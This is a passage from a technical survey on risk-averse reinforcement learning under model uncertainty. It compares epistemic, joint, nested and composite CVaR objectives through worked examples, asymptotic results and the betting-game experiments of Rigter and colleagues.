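A planner that picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse and a form of model exploitation. Lobo and colleagues also prove that this bias disappears on average if the planner maximises the posterior mean of $J$ and the prior is correct. Given the data, the true model is then distributed as the posterior describes, so the estimate for whichever policy the planner picks is right on average. Adding epistemic CVaR lowers the estimate, so the policy does at least as well as predicted on average. Averaging over the models is therefore enough to remove the systematic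 overestimate, and CVaR is needed only to guard against choosing a policy that does very badly in some of them.

### The worst model in a set

A robust MDP protects against model error without assigning probabilities to the models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) builds a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen confidence, then finds the policy with the best worst-case value over that region. The policy's true value is no lower than this worst case with at least the chosen confidence. This resembles the percentile guarantee, and *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) uses robust MDPs to approximate the percentile criterion.

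This protection often leads to excessive caution. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with one decision and three outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over their probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, roughly what an agent would believe after seeing the outcomes that many times. The paper gives the last row of this table, and the other rows can be calculated from the posterior.

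| Criterion, at a level of 20% | Value | Assumed chance of the −1 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.19 | 4.8% |
| Percentile | 0.15 | 7.7% |
| Epistemic CVaR | 0.10 | 12.1% |
| Worst model in the credible region | 0.025 | 18% |

Under the posterior, there is only about a 2% chance that the −1 outcome has a probability above 18%, so a region meant for a 20% level protects against a much rarer error. The region allows the same total deviation from the average model in every direction, although only a shift towards the −1 outcome does harm. Planning with many states is more conservative still, because the tractable robust MDPs are the rectangular ones, which allow every estimate to be wrong in the harmful direction at once.

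Chen and Bowling add that a worst case over the full posterior usually makes no sense. A Dirichlet posterior gives some density to every possible transition probability, so its worst model makes the −1 outcome certain. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, take a middle course by using nested sets of parameters, each with its own probability, and planning for the worst distribution consistent with all of them.

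### Small ensembles reduce CVaR to the worst member

With an ensemble, epistemic CVaR can turn back into a worst case. If there are $m$ equally weighted models, each has probability $1/m$, and the adversary may raise this to $1/(\alpha m)$. When $\alpha\le 1/m$ it can put all the probability on one model, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha^M\big(J(\pi,M)\big)=\min_{i\le m} J(\pi,M_i).$$

With five models, every $\alpha$ of 0.2 or below gives the same objective and the same policy, so lowering $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.05 does not make the agent more careful. At $\alpha=0.05$, the ensemble needs 40 models for CVaR to average over the two worst.

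The worst member's prediction is also a noisy estimate of the average return over the worst fifth of the posterior. Suppose the five models are independent draws from the posterior for action B, in which the bad model has probability 0.2. There is a 33% chance that all five draws miss the bad model, and the worst member then predicts a return of 12. Over many such ensembles, the worst member's prediction averages 5.3, while the epistemic CVaR is 2. Averaging the worst 200 of 1,000 sampled models gives about 2.25. The worst member of a small ensemble can therefore give a less conservative estimate than the level $\alpha$ suggests, even when the members are independent posterior samples. Networks trained on the same data may be far from such samples.

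### Applying CVaR to the posterior at every step

Epistemic CVaR, as described so far, is a static measure. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, use a nested version. They assume that the next state depends on the current state, the action and a random quantity, such as customer demand, whose distribution has an unknown parameter $\theta$. The planner's state includes the current posterior $\mu$ over $\theta$, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every step. Written for rewards, their Bellman equation is

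$$V_t(s,\mu)=\max_a\;\text{CVaR}_\alpha^{\theta\sim\mu}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)+V_{t+1}(s',\mu')\mid\theta\big]\Big),$$

where $s'$ and $\mu'$ are the next state and the updated posterior. The inner expectation averages over luck, and the CVaR covers the uncertainty about $\theta$ that remains at that moment.

The nested form makes the objective time-consistent, meaning that a plan made at the start remains optimal as the episode unfolds. Static epistemic CVaR lacks this property. Suppose an agent attempts a task twice and earns 1 for each success. It succeeds half the time in the bad model, which has posterior probability 0.2, and 90% of the time in the good model. After the first attempt, it can take a guaranteed 0.6 instead of trying again. At $\alpha=0.2$, static epistemic CVaR depends only on the bad model, so the best plan is to take the 0.6 whatever happens first. But after one success,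 the probability of the bad model falls to 0.12. An agent that recomputes epistemic CVaR then values the second attempt at 0.66, so it abandons the plan and tries again. The nested form avoids this conflict because its Bellman equation includes the later calculation in the original plan.

Lin and Zhou (2023), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, extend the formulation to infinite-horizon discounted problems. They prove that there is a unique optimal value function and that a stationary policy based on the state and the posterior attains it. Computing that policy requires approximation because including the posterior makes the state space continuous.

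In the nested objective, $\theta$ is drawn afresh from the current posterior at each step, and the adversary can reweight each draw by up to a factor of $1/\alpha$. This can make the objective much more cautious. Suppose there are ten successive choices like B, each with its own independent unknown, paying 2 with probability 0.2 and 12 otherwise. The expected total is 100. At $\alpha=0.2$, static epistemic CVaR gives a total of 82, which corresponds to about 3.8 bad payments. The nested version gives 20, which corresponds to ten bad payments.

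Lin and colleagues present an inequality to show that nesting is always the more cautious choice, although the next sentence in their paper misstates its direction. The inequality compares nesting with an objective that applies CVaR to the first step and then takes a plain average over the updated posterior, instead of keeping one unknown model fixed throughout. But nesting can be less cautious than epistemic CVaR with a fixed model. For the agent that attempts the task twice, the static value is 1.00 and the nested value is 1.08. The static adversary makes the bad model certain for both attempts, but after a first success, the nested adversary has to start from the improved posterior. Nesting therefore adds the most caution when each step brings a new unknown, and it can reduce caution when the agent keeps learning about the same one.

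### One budget for bad models and bad luck

Joint CVaR covers bad luck as well as model error. In their Proposition 1, Rigter and colleagues show exactly how it divides its protection between the two. An adversary multiplies the prior probability of each model $M$ by $\delta(M)$, and each transition within that model by a factor $\xi_M$. Joint CVaR equals the lowest expected return that it can reach while

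$$\delta(M)\;\xi_M(s_0,a_0,s_1)\,\xi_M(s_1,a_1,s_2)\cdots\xi_M(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)\;\le\;\frac1\alpha$$

for every model and every path of length $H$. The proof starts from the probability of a path for an agent that updates its beliefs as it goes. The successive updates cancel, leaving the prior average of each model's own path probability. If no term in that average grows by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$, neither does the path's total probability, which is the condition in the dual form of CVaR. For equality, $\xi_M$ must be allowed to depend on the earlier part of the episode, as in the theorem for a single model.

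Because the budget applies to a product, the adversary can use it on either factor or both. Suppose a bad model has probability 0.1 and produces a crash in 2% of episodes, so the joint probability is 0.2%. At $\alpha=0.05$, the adversary can make the bad model certain, which multiplies its probability by 10, and double the crash rate within it. It can also leave the model's probability alone and raise the crash rate twentyfold. Either way, the joint probability rises to 4%.

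In a noisy environment, nearly all of the joint CVaR penalty comes from randomness within each model. In the earlier normal example, with standard deviations of 10 within each model and 1 across models, the joint penalty at $\alpha=0.2$ was 14.07. Only 0.14 of that comes from shifting probability towards worse models, whereas epistemic CVaR shifts the mean by 1.40. Joint CVaR can therefore rank a slightly less noisy policy above one that is safer against model error.

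### Separate levels, or one entropic measure

Planners who care about both risks can avoid this competition by setting two levels. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, define a composite risk that first measures the risk of the return within each model and then measures the risk of the result across models. With CVaR in both places, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha_E}^{M}\big(\text{CVaR}_{\alpha_A}(G\mid M)\big).$$

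Setting $\alpha_A=1$ gives epistemic CVaR, and setting $\alpha_E=1$ gives the return CVaR averaged over the models. The adversary now has separate budgets, $1/\alpha_E$ for models and $1/\alpha_A$ for events within a model. In the normal example with both levels at 0.2, the penalty is 14.0 for randomness within a model plus 1.40 for uncertainty about the model, or 15.4 in total. The penalty for model uncertainty does not shrink as the environment gets noisier.

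Eriksson and colleagues compare composite risk with the version that only averages over models. On returns from a mixture of 100 normal distributions, the composite value came closer to the CVaR of the pooled returns, especially at small $\alpha$, which they count in its favour. The ranking reverses in the normal example, where the averaged version gives 14.0 and the composite version 15.4, against a pooled penalty of 14.07. Closeness to pooled CVaR is also a poor test for a planner who chose two levels, because pooled CVaR doesn't depend on which model produced each return.

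Another route replaces CVaR with the entropic risk measure, which uses an aversion parameter $\beta>0$:

$$\text{ERM}_\beta(Z)=-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta Z}\big].$$

*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) uses the entropic risk measure because applying it within each model and then across models gives the same number as applying it once to the return with both the model and the outcomes random. CVaR lacks this property. For normal returns, the entropic penalty is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2)$, where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the variance. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply the same measure to $J$ alone, which keeps only the $\sigma_E^2$ term.

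The entropic measure depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling them quadruples the penalty on a normally distributed return. RASR therefore also treats the entropic value at risk, the highest value of $\text{ERM}_\beta(Z)+\tfrac1\beta\log\alpha$ over all $\beta$. Like CVaR, it takes a level $\alpha$, and it never exceeds CVaR at the same level. At $\alpha=0.2$, it subtracts 1.79 standard deviations from the mean of a normally distributed return, while CVaR subtracts 1.40.

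The efficient algorithms in RASR assume that the environment draws a new model at every step, independently of earlier draws. RASR proves that the entropic objective then equals the entropic risk of the return in the posterior's average model. The planner therefore needs only the mean of each transition probability, and it treats a 1% estimate based on 100 trials the same as one based on 10,000. The aversion to model uncertainty that motivated the method has no separate effect. It would have none under joint CVaR either, because the return has the same distribution as in the average model. In the betting game, six straight losses had almost no probability under that model. Fresh draws at every step made nested CVaR more cautious in the example of ten separate unknowns, but there the CVaR applied to each draw separately, whereas here the draws are part of the ordinary randomness in the return.

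### Errors that every candidate shares

The adversary in all these theorems can only multiply probabilities that the posterior already assigns, so a model with posterior probability 0 stays at 0 at every $\alpha$. Rigter and colleagues define the adversary's choices on the set of models that the prior allows. Lin and colleagues assume that the true parameter belongs to the chosen family, for example that customers arrive at random at a constant rate. If customers really come in bursts, more data narrow the posterior around the best constant rate, so CVaR adds less caution even though the model is still wrong.

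An ensemble has the same weakness. Its members may all lack a variable that matters, or share training data that never covers some region. If they all make the same wrong prediction, epistemic CVaR equals the plain average, so the risk penalty is 0.

Return CVaR sometimes protects against an error that all the models share. Suppose every member of an ensemble gives a 5% chance of a slip at each of 100 steps, and the true rate is 8%. Epistemic CVaR corresponds to 5 slips, while return CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ corresponds to 9.9, which is more than the 8 expected at the true rate. In Rigter and colleagues' proposition, the whole budget goes to the transitions when the models agree, so joint CVaR gives the same protection. This works because the models give the slip too low a probability, but not zero. If they all gave it zero probability, no version of CVaR would help.

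A bad prior causes a subtler failure, in which the posterior includes the true model but gives it too little weight. Suppose B returns 2 in a fifth of situations like this one, but an overconfident prior has left the bad model with a posterior probability of 0.02. At $\alpha=0.2$, the adversary can multiply that by at most 5, to 0.1, although the correct probability is 0.2. The epistemic CVaR of B is then 11, so the planner prefers B to A, whose value is 10, even though B's true average is also 10. Lobo and colleagues' result on the optimizer's curse does not hold here, because its proof assumes that the true model is drawn from the prior.

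### Learning during the episode

Most of the policies so far have been fixed, whereas an agent that learns as it goes can drop B after one bad payment. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between A, which has an expected payment of 10, and B, which always pays 2 or always pays 12. Here is the total expected return in each model for three policies:

| Policy | B pays 2 | B pays 12 | Posterior mean | Epistemic CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ |
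|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Always B | 40 | 240 | 200 | 40 |
| Try B once, then keep the better action | 192 | 240 | 230.4 | 192 |

Committing to B carries a risk penalty of 160. Trying it once cuts the penalty to 38.4, because a wrong guess then leads to one bad payment instead of twenty. At $\alpha=0.2$ the planner still narrowly prefers A. At $\alpha=0.25$ the adversary can no longer make the bad model certain, and trying B once becomes the best choice, with a value of 201.6. A planner that considers only fixed policies would miss this option. Allowing the policy to learn can never lower the best achievable epistemic CVaR, because a learning policy can ignore what it observes.

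A policy can do some learning without an explicit memory. In a cancer treatment example from Lobo and colleagues, the patient's current state reveals something about how that patient responds to chemotherapy, so a policy that looks only at the state can adapt the dose. This requires the patient's response to stay the same during treatment. If the planner assumes a newly drawn model at every step, past responses carry no information about future ones, and the planner assigns no value to adapting. Lin and colleagues' formulation keeps this value because it updates the posterior between draws.

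The benefit also depends on the agent being able to continue after its first mistake. If taking B in the bad model ended the episode with a large loss, trying it once would be as dangerous as committing to it, and the agent would have to rely on data it had already collected.

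## Asymptotic results: how each kind of caution shrinks as data accumulate

An agent that cannot recover from a mistake depends on the data it already has, so it matters how fast each CVaR objective becomes less cautious as the dataset grows. For a single decision with normal distributions, one formula gives this rate, and it largely carries over to longer problems.

### One decision and n samples

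In a simple example, an agent tries an action whose outcome is normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 10 and an unknown mean. If the agent starts from a flat prior, which favours no value of the mean, then after $n$ tries its posterior for the mean is normal, centred on the sample average, with standard deviation $10/\sqrt n$.

The CVaR of a normal variable lies a fixed number of standard deviations below its mean. The standard normal density $\phi$ satisfies $x\phi(x) = -\phi'(x)$, so the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of a standard normal variable is

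$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)} x\,\phi(x)\,dx = -\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha} = -k_\alpha ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the factor $k_\alpha$ is 1.755. Each risk penalty is this factor times the standard deviation of whatever the objective treats as random.

| Samples | Standard deviation of the posterior | Epistemic penalty | Return penalty | Joint penalty |
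|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8.78 | 17.55 | 19.62 |
| 25 | 2 | 3.51 | 17.55 | 17.90 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.76 | 17.55 | 17.64 |

The epistemic penalty and the error in the sample average both fall as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving either takes four times as much data. At every $n$, the sample average minus the penalty lies below the true mean in 96% of datasets, because the penalty equals 1.755 standard deviations of the sample average.

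The return penalty does not shrink as data accumulate. Even with unlimited data, an agent that maximises return CVaR prefers a certain return of 0 to an action with mean 15 and standard deviation 10, because the penalty of 17.55 makes the action's value negative. That may be the right choice for someone who fears a bad outcome, but it does not reflect uncertainty about the model.

### Why joint CVaR barely notices a lack of data

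Joint CVaR applies to the next outcome itself, which differs from the sample average by the sum of two independent normal errors. The error in the estimated mean has standard deviation $\sigma_E$, and the noise in the outcome has standard deviation $\sigma_A$. Variances of independent errors add, so the joint penalty is $k_\alpha\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2}$.

Rigter and colleagues (2022) derive this for one step of an MDP with a one-dimensional state. They assume that the value of the next state $s'$ changes linearly around its predicted position $\mu_0$, with slope $K$, and obtain

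$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(s')\big) = V(\mu_0) - k_\alpha\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2}.$$

Because of the slope, disagreement about the next state has no effect where all nearby states are equally valuable. In the one-decision example, $K$ is 1.

The sum under the square root has a large effect on how the caution fades. With $\sigma_E = \sigma_A/\sqrt n$, the joint penalty exceeds the return penalty by

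$$k_\alpha\,\sigma_A\Big(\sqrt{1+\tfrac1n}-1\Big) \approx \frac{k_\alpha\,\sigma_A}{2n}.$$

This excess is the whole contribution of model uncertainty, and it shrinks as $1/n$, from 2.07 at $n=4$ to 0.35 at $n=25$ and 0.09 at $n=100$. Between 4 and 100 samples, the excess shrinks about 24-fold, compared with fivefold for the epistemic penalty.

Now the agent chooses between two actions with equal noise, one tried 4 times and the other 100 times. A planner using epistemic CVaR picks the less-tested action only if its sample average is at least 7.02 higher. Under joint CVaR a lead of 1.98 is enough, and under return CVaR any lead is enough. The posterior standard deviation of the difference between the two means is 5.1, so the less-tested action has a 35% chance of being worse at a lead of 1.98, compared with 8% at a lead of 7.02.

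The gap matters more when there are many poorly tested options, because the planner picks whichever looks best. Suppose ten actions have been tried 4 times each, and all are truly 5 points worse than another action tried 100 times. The planner picks one of the ten bad actions about 81% of the time under return CVaR, 57% under joint CVaR and 9% under epistemic CVaR. These errors are a simple form of model exploitation, and joint CVaR prevents only about a third of those made under return CVaR.

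The example puts joint CVaR at a disadvantage, because when uncertainty about a mean comes from averaging noisy samples, $\sigma_E$ can never exceed $\sigma_A$. Rigter and colleagues considered a different case, in which a policy enters states that the dataset does not cover and the models extrapolate in different directions. There $\sigma_E$ may be several times $\sigma_A$. With $\sigma_E = 30$ and $\sigma_A = 10$, the joint penalty is 55.5 and the epistemic penalty 52.6, so the two objectives hardly differ, and in a deterministic environment they coincide. Joint CVaR therefore guards against unfamiliar regions, provided that the ensemble disagrees there, but it does so poorly in noisy regions with little data.

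### The rate over many steps

In a Bayesian risk MDP, the planner applies CVaR over the posterior at every step. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the difference between the resulting value and the true value of a fixed policy $\pi$. They assume finitely many states and actions, known rewards, a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ and a posterior that stays fixed while the agent plans. The agent estimates every transition probability separately, starting from a uniform Dirichlet prior. The recorded transitions are independent, and as their total number $N$ grows, a positive share $\bar n_s$ of them comes from each state $s$ and the action that $\pi$ takes there.

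Let $V^\pi$ be the true value function, $V^{\text{risk}}$ the Bayesian risk value and $P$ the true transition matrix under $\pi$. With their risk level converted (it is one minus $\alpha$), the theorem is

$$\sqrt N\,(I-\gamma P)\,(V^{\text{risk}}-V^\pi)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathcal N\big(-\gamma k_\alpha\sigma,\ \text{diag}(\gamma^2\sigma^2)\big),\qquad \sigma_s^2=\frac{\text{Var}\big(V^\pi(s')\mid s\big)}{\bar n_s}.$$

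The arrow means that the distribution of the left side approaches the normal distribution on the right. The mean is negative, so the Bayesian risk value is too low on average. The rearranged formula after the theorem in the paper has the opposite sign, which appears to be a slip, since it would make the Bayesian risk value too high.

The same factor $k_\alpha$ appears as in the one-decision example, and solving for the value shows where the caution comes from. The matrix $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ has entries $D(s,x)$, the expected discounted number of visits to state $x$ for an agent that starts in $s$. If $N_x$ is the number of recorded transitions from $x$ under the policy's action, the average penalty is approximately

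$$\gamma\,k_\alpha\sum_x D(s,x)\,\frac{\text{sd}\big(V^\pi(s')\mid x\big)}{\sqrt{N_x}} .$$

Each visit to a state adds a penalty that depends on how much data the agent has there. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the standard deviation of the next state's value is 1 everywhere. A policy makes 9 discounted visits to a state with 10,000 recorded transitions and 1 visit to a state with 100. The first state adds 0.14 to the total penalty and the second adds 0.16, so more than half the penalty comes from a tenth of the visits.

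The visits in each row of the matrix add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the nested penalty can reach 10 times the penalty for a single visit at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 times at 0.99. The static epistemic CVaR penalty grows more slowly because estimation errors in different states partly cancel. For example, with ten states that have equal amounts of data, and a next state equally likely to be any of the ten, the nested penalty at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 10 times the penalty for a single visit and the static penalty is 3.3 times. Both shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, so in this example nested CVaR stays about three times as cautious however much data arrives.

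The theorem gives a zero penalty wherever the next state's value never varies, as in a deterministic environment, but a smaller penalty that fades faster remains there. If an event has never occurred in 100 trials and its probability has a uniform prior, that probability averages 3.9% over the worst 5% of the posterior. After 1,000 trials without the event, the average is 0.40%. Caution about unseen disasters therefore fades as $1/n$, which is reasonable if the trials resemble the situation in which the agent will act.

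Wang and Zhou checked the theorem on Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes. They recorded one long run of the best policy, computed the Bayesian risk value from it, and repeated this 500 times for datasets of 10,000 to 1,000,000 transitions. For the one cell they examined, the distribution of the scaled gap approached the predicted normal curve. Transitions from a single run are not independent, so the result seems to hold under some violation of the independence assumption. But even the smallest dataset averages 625 transitions per cell, so the test doesn't show how accurate the formula is when data are scarce and caution matters most.

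The independence assumption can fail more badly in practice, as it did in the mail-order data that Mannor and colleagues studied. A posterior that treats such records as independent narrows too quickly.

An earlier result covers finite datasets but is too loose to use for planning. *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations* (Wang and Zhou, 2023) bounds the gap between the Bayesian risk value and the true value by a multiple of $m^{-1/3}$, where $m$ is the number of transitions recorded at the least-visited state. For a 16-state problem with $\gamma = 0.8$, rewards of at most 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound holds with 90% confidence only once each state has about two million recorded transitions. Even then the bound is 200, while no value in this problem can exceed 5.

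### What remains with unlimited data

As the dataset grows, the posterior concentrates on the true model and epistemic CVaR approaches the plain expected return. Lin and Zhou give this as a known property of Bayesian risk MDPs in the offline setting, where the optimal value converges to that of the true MDP. The agent ends up with the policy it would have chosen had it known the dynamics.

As data accumulate, joint CVaR approaches the return CVaR of the true model, so it still accounts for randomness in returns. The same holds for composite risk, which measures the risk within each model and then the risk across models. Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, prove this for a planner that applies composite risk at every step. If the posterior mean tends to the true parameter and the posterior variance to zero, the optimal values converge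 uniformly over states to the true model's optimal values under the inner risk measure, and the optimal actions converge too.

In the one-decision example, composite risk with both levels at 0.1 gives penalties of 26.3, 21.1 and 19.3 for 4, 25 and 100 samples. Like the joint penalties, these shrink towards 17.55, but the penalties at 4 and 100 samples differ by 7.02, the full epistemic margin. A planner that accounts for both risks can therefore keep a strong preference for well-tested actions by measuring the risks separately.

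Ma and colleagues also show that if the value changes in proportion to an error in the parameter, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ observations when the planner takes a plain average over the posterior. Their direct bound for CVaR is slower, at $t^{-1/4}$, but they point out that the CVaR of a non-negative error is at most $1/\alpha$ times its average, so the $1/\sqrt t$ rate holds for CVaR too. They also obtain a rate of $1/t$ under conditions they call mild. A zero slope in the value at the true parameter is sufficient, but the one-decision example does not meet this condition because its value moves one for one with the unknown mean.

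### States and actions that the data never reach

All these limits assume that data keep arriving where they are needed. Wang and Zhou's 2025 theorem requires that, for every state, a positive share of the data come from taking the policy's own action there. They note that this happens when the policy itself collects the data and can get from any state to any other. Offline reinforcement learning usually evaluates a different policy from the one that produced the dataset, so the condition may fail where the two policies choose different actions.

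In Wang and Zhou's earlier paper, the agent updates its posterior on a stream of transitions generated by another policy. The posterior concentrates on the truth for state-action pairs that appear infinitely often, but for the rest it eventually stops changing and stays spread out. The learned values converge to the solution under this limiting posterior, which is the true optimum if every pair appears infinitely often.

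Epistemic CVaR is meant to keep the agent cautious about poorly tested actions, but this caution can also make it reject better ones. Suppose an action is truly 5 points better than a fully known alternative, but the agent only ever has 4 samples of it. The penalty stays at 8.78, and in about 77% of datasets the action's sample average doesn't exceed the alternative's value by that much, so the agent permanently passes up the better action.

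When an agent collects its own data, its caution about an action can fail to shrink, because it learns nothing new about actions it avoids. Wang and Zhou (2025) tested ten actions whose average reward depended on a randomly drawn context. Their algorithm draws $1/\alpha$ values from each action's posterior and picks the action whose lowest draw is highest. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and $0.2$ it lost less reward over the whole run than Thompson sampling, a standard method that uses a single draw. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it had the smallest loss early on, around 50,000 rounds, but the largest by 200,000. Wang and Zhou attribute this to the cautious version's preference for actions that already look safe.

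Epistemic CVaR can also apply far too little caution to an untried action, depending on the prior. With a uniform Dirichlet prior over $S$ possible next states, the expected value of the next state has a prior standard deviation of $\text{sd}(V)/\sqrt{S+1}$, where $\text{sd}(V)$ is the standard deviation of values across states. If there are 1,000 states whose values have mean 50 and standard deviation 10, the prior standard deviation is only 0.32. Epistemic CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ then rates an untried action at 49.4, leaving discounting aside. An action that has reliably led to a state with value 45 rates lower, so the planner chooses the untried action.

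The seemingly neutral prior encodes a belief that every action is equally likely to lead to any state, and this belief is stronger when there are more states. Wang and Zhou say the choice of prior is not crucial for their theorem. That is true where data are plentiful, but the agent's beliefs about an untried action come entirely from the prior.

### When every candidate model is wrong

The convergence results also assume that the true dynamics belong to the family of models under consideration. Bayes' rule shows what happens under misspecification. For two candidates $M_1$ and $M_2$ and independent observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

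$$\log\frac{P(M_1\mid D)}{P(M_2\mid D)}=\log\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{M_1(x_i)}{M_2(x_i)} .$$

By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches the difference between the two models' Kullback-Leibler divergences from the truth. The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the closer model, even if it is not close enough to be useful. With a finite list of candidates, all the posterior probability ends up on the closest one, unless there is an exact tie.

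Suppose a failure has a true probability of 10%, and the agent considers only two models, initially equally probable, that put it at 1% and 5%. The average is 3%, and epistemic CVaR at any level up to 0.5 plans for 5%, which is two percentage points above the average. After 100 observations with 10 failures, the odds for the 5% model are about 240,000 to 1. The margin is then practically zero, and more data would only make the planner more confident in a rate that is half the true one.

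Restricted families often make the posterior too narrow as well. Ma and colleagues give an example where the posterior settles on the truth, a standard inventory model in which daily demand follows a Poisson distribution with an unknown rate. After $t$ days, the posterior variance of the rate is about the average demand divided by $t$. But suppose customers place one order of 30 units on a tenth of days and order nothing on the rest. Average demand is then 3 units a day, and after 400 days the posterior standard deviation is about 0.09. The sample average over 400 such days has a standard deviation of 0.45, about five times as large.

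The estimated rate converges to the correct value, 3, but the shape of the distribution stays wrong. A Poisson model with rate 3 gives a day with 30 orders a probability of about $4\times10^{-20}$. Epistemic CVaR doesn't guard against such a day because every likely model gives it practically zero probability. Return CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ can raise the probability twentyfold, but it remains negligible.

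A table with a separate probability for every next state, as in Wang and Zhou's theorem, avoids errors from assuming the wrong form for the transition distribution. It can still be wrong if the recorded state omits something that affects the transitions, or if the environment changes after the agent has collected its data.

A return penalty that never shrinks has some value here, as in the earlier example of slips whose rate every model underestimated. In the one-decision example, suppose the samples come from a test site where outcomes run 3 points higher than in deployment. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the epistemic penalty drops below 3 at 35 samples, and from then on the planner overestimates the action's average return in deployment. The overestimate is 1.24 at 100 samples and approaches 3 as data accumulate. The return penalty stays at 17.55, so it covers the whole error with any amount of data.

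But a penalty can cover the prediction error without improving the choice of action. Suppose action B is truly 1 point worse than action A, but the test site overstates only B's value, by 3 points, so that B appears 2 points better. If both have a noise of 10, return CVaR subtracts 17.55 from each and the planner still picks B. If B's noise is 12, its penalty is 3.51 larger than A's and the planner picks A. If B's noise is only 5, return CVaR increases B's apparent lead by 8.77 points. The constant penalty leads to a better policy only when the badly modelled actions are also the noisy ones, as they probably were in the grid test by Chow and colleagues.

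## Small experiments in which the possible true models are known

The penalties calculated so far are for policies fixed in advance. A few experiments instead run complete planners on problems small enough that a short list or simple formula describes every possible true model. The experimenter can then score each policy in the true environment, and readers can check parts of the results by hand.

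### A planner that searches against an adversary

Rigter and colleagues solve their game for joint CVaR with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of an episode, focusing on the promising ones. In each simulated step, the search draws the next state from the adversary's perturbed probabilities and updates the posterior by Bayes' rule.

The adversary can choose from infinitely many perturbations, so the search adds them slowly, allowing about $n^{0.2}$ at a point it has visited $n$ times. The planner runs 100,000 simulations before the first move and 25,000 before each later one, so even the most visited point has only about ten perturbations. Because it can try so few, the planner fits a statistical model to the perturbations tried so far and adds the one that might do the most harm.

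Rigter and colleagues also added perturbations at random, with twice as many simulations. At $\alpha = 0.03$, the CVaR fell from 9.98 to 8.24 in a betting game and from 23.51 to 16.06 in a navigation task, while the average returns rose. If the adversary misses the worst perturbations, the planner is less cautious than its $\alpha$ implies.

The flaw that Hau and colleagues found doesn't affect the scores below, because they come from episodes that the planners actually played.

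### The betting game

The agent starts with 10 units of money and plays six rounds. In each round it can stake 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units if it has them, and it wins or loses that amount. Its return is the money it holds at the end. The unknown chance of winning, $p$, again has a Beta(10/11, 1/11) prior, with a mean of 10/11. Most games drawn from this prior are almost sure wins and a few are almost sure losses.

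Rigter and colleagues played 2,000 games per planner and drew a new $p$ from the prior for each game. The two most important baselines are the averaged-model planner, which replaces the unknown $p$ with 10/11 and maximises return CVaR in that single model, and the risk-neutral planner, which keeps the posterior and maximises the expected return.

| Planner | CVaR at 0.03 | CVaR at 0.2 | Average |
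|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CVaR, $\alpha = 0.03$ | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Averaged model, $\alpha = 0.03$ | 0.00 | 10.45 | 15.72 |
| Joint CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Averaged model, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.00 | 19.33 | 39.86 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |

At $\alpha = 0.03$ the averaged-model planner had a CVaR of 0.00, which means that its worst 60 games all ended with no money. It could have kept its 10 units by never betting.

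The failure comes from the runs of losses that the averaged model all but rules out. Under the prior, the probability of six straight losses is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^6\big] = \frac{1}{11}\cdot\frac{12}{22}\cdot\frac{23}{33}\cdot\frac{34}{44}\cdot\frac{45}{55}\cdot\frac{56}{66} \approx 1.9\%.$$

Each factor is the chance of another loss given the losses so far, so it starts at 9% and rises to 55% after one loss and 85% after five. In the averaged model, where $p$ is fixed at 10/11, every factor stays at 1/11 and the product is about 0.00006%. At $\alpha = 0.03$ the adversary can multiply either product by 33, which makes six straight losses 62% likely under the prior but only 0.002% likely in the averaged model.

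If an agent stakes 1 unit in every round, the worst 3% of its games in the averaged model end with 11.1 units on average, which is more than it would have without betting. When $p$ is drawn from the prior, the worst 3% end with 4.8 units on average.

Not betting is the best policy at this level. The adversary can turn the first bet into a certain loss, and every later bet is then more likely to lose than to win. In the averaged model the adversary can also force the first loss, but it can then raise the chance of a second loss to only 28%, so betting still looks attractive.

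At this level of safety, the joint planner averages 10.00, while the risk-neutral planner averages 59.36. The joint planner also never learns whether its game is a good one, because a stake of 0 reveals nothing. A single 1-unit bet would raise its estimate of the chance of winning from 91% to 95% after a win, or cut it to 45% after a loss. That information would be worth the risk to an agent that was going to play the same game many times.

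At $\alpha = 0.2$, the joint planner's CVaR is less than one standard error higher than the averaged-model planner's. Compared with the risk-neutral planner, its CVaR is 3 units higher (about two standard errors) and its average return is 12.5 units lower.

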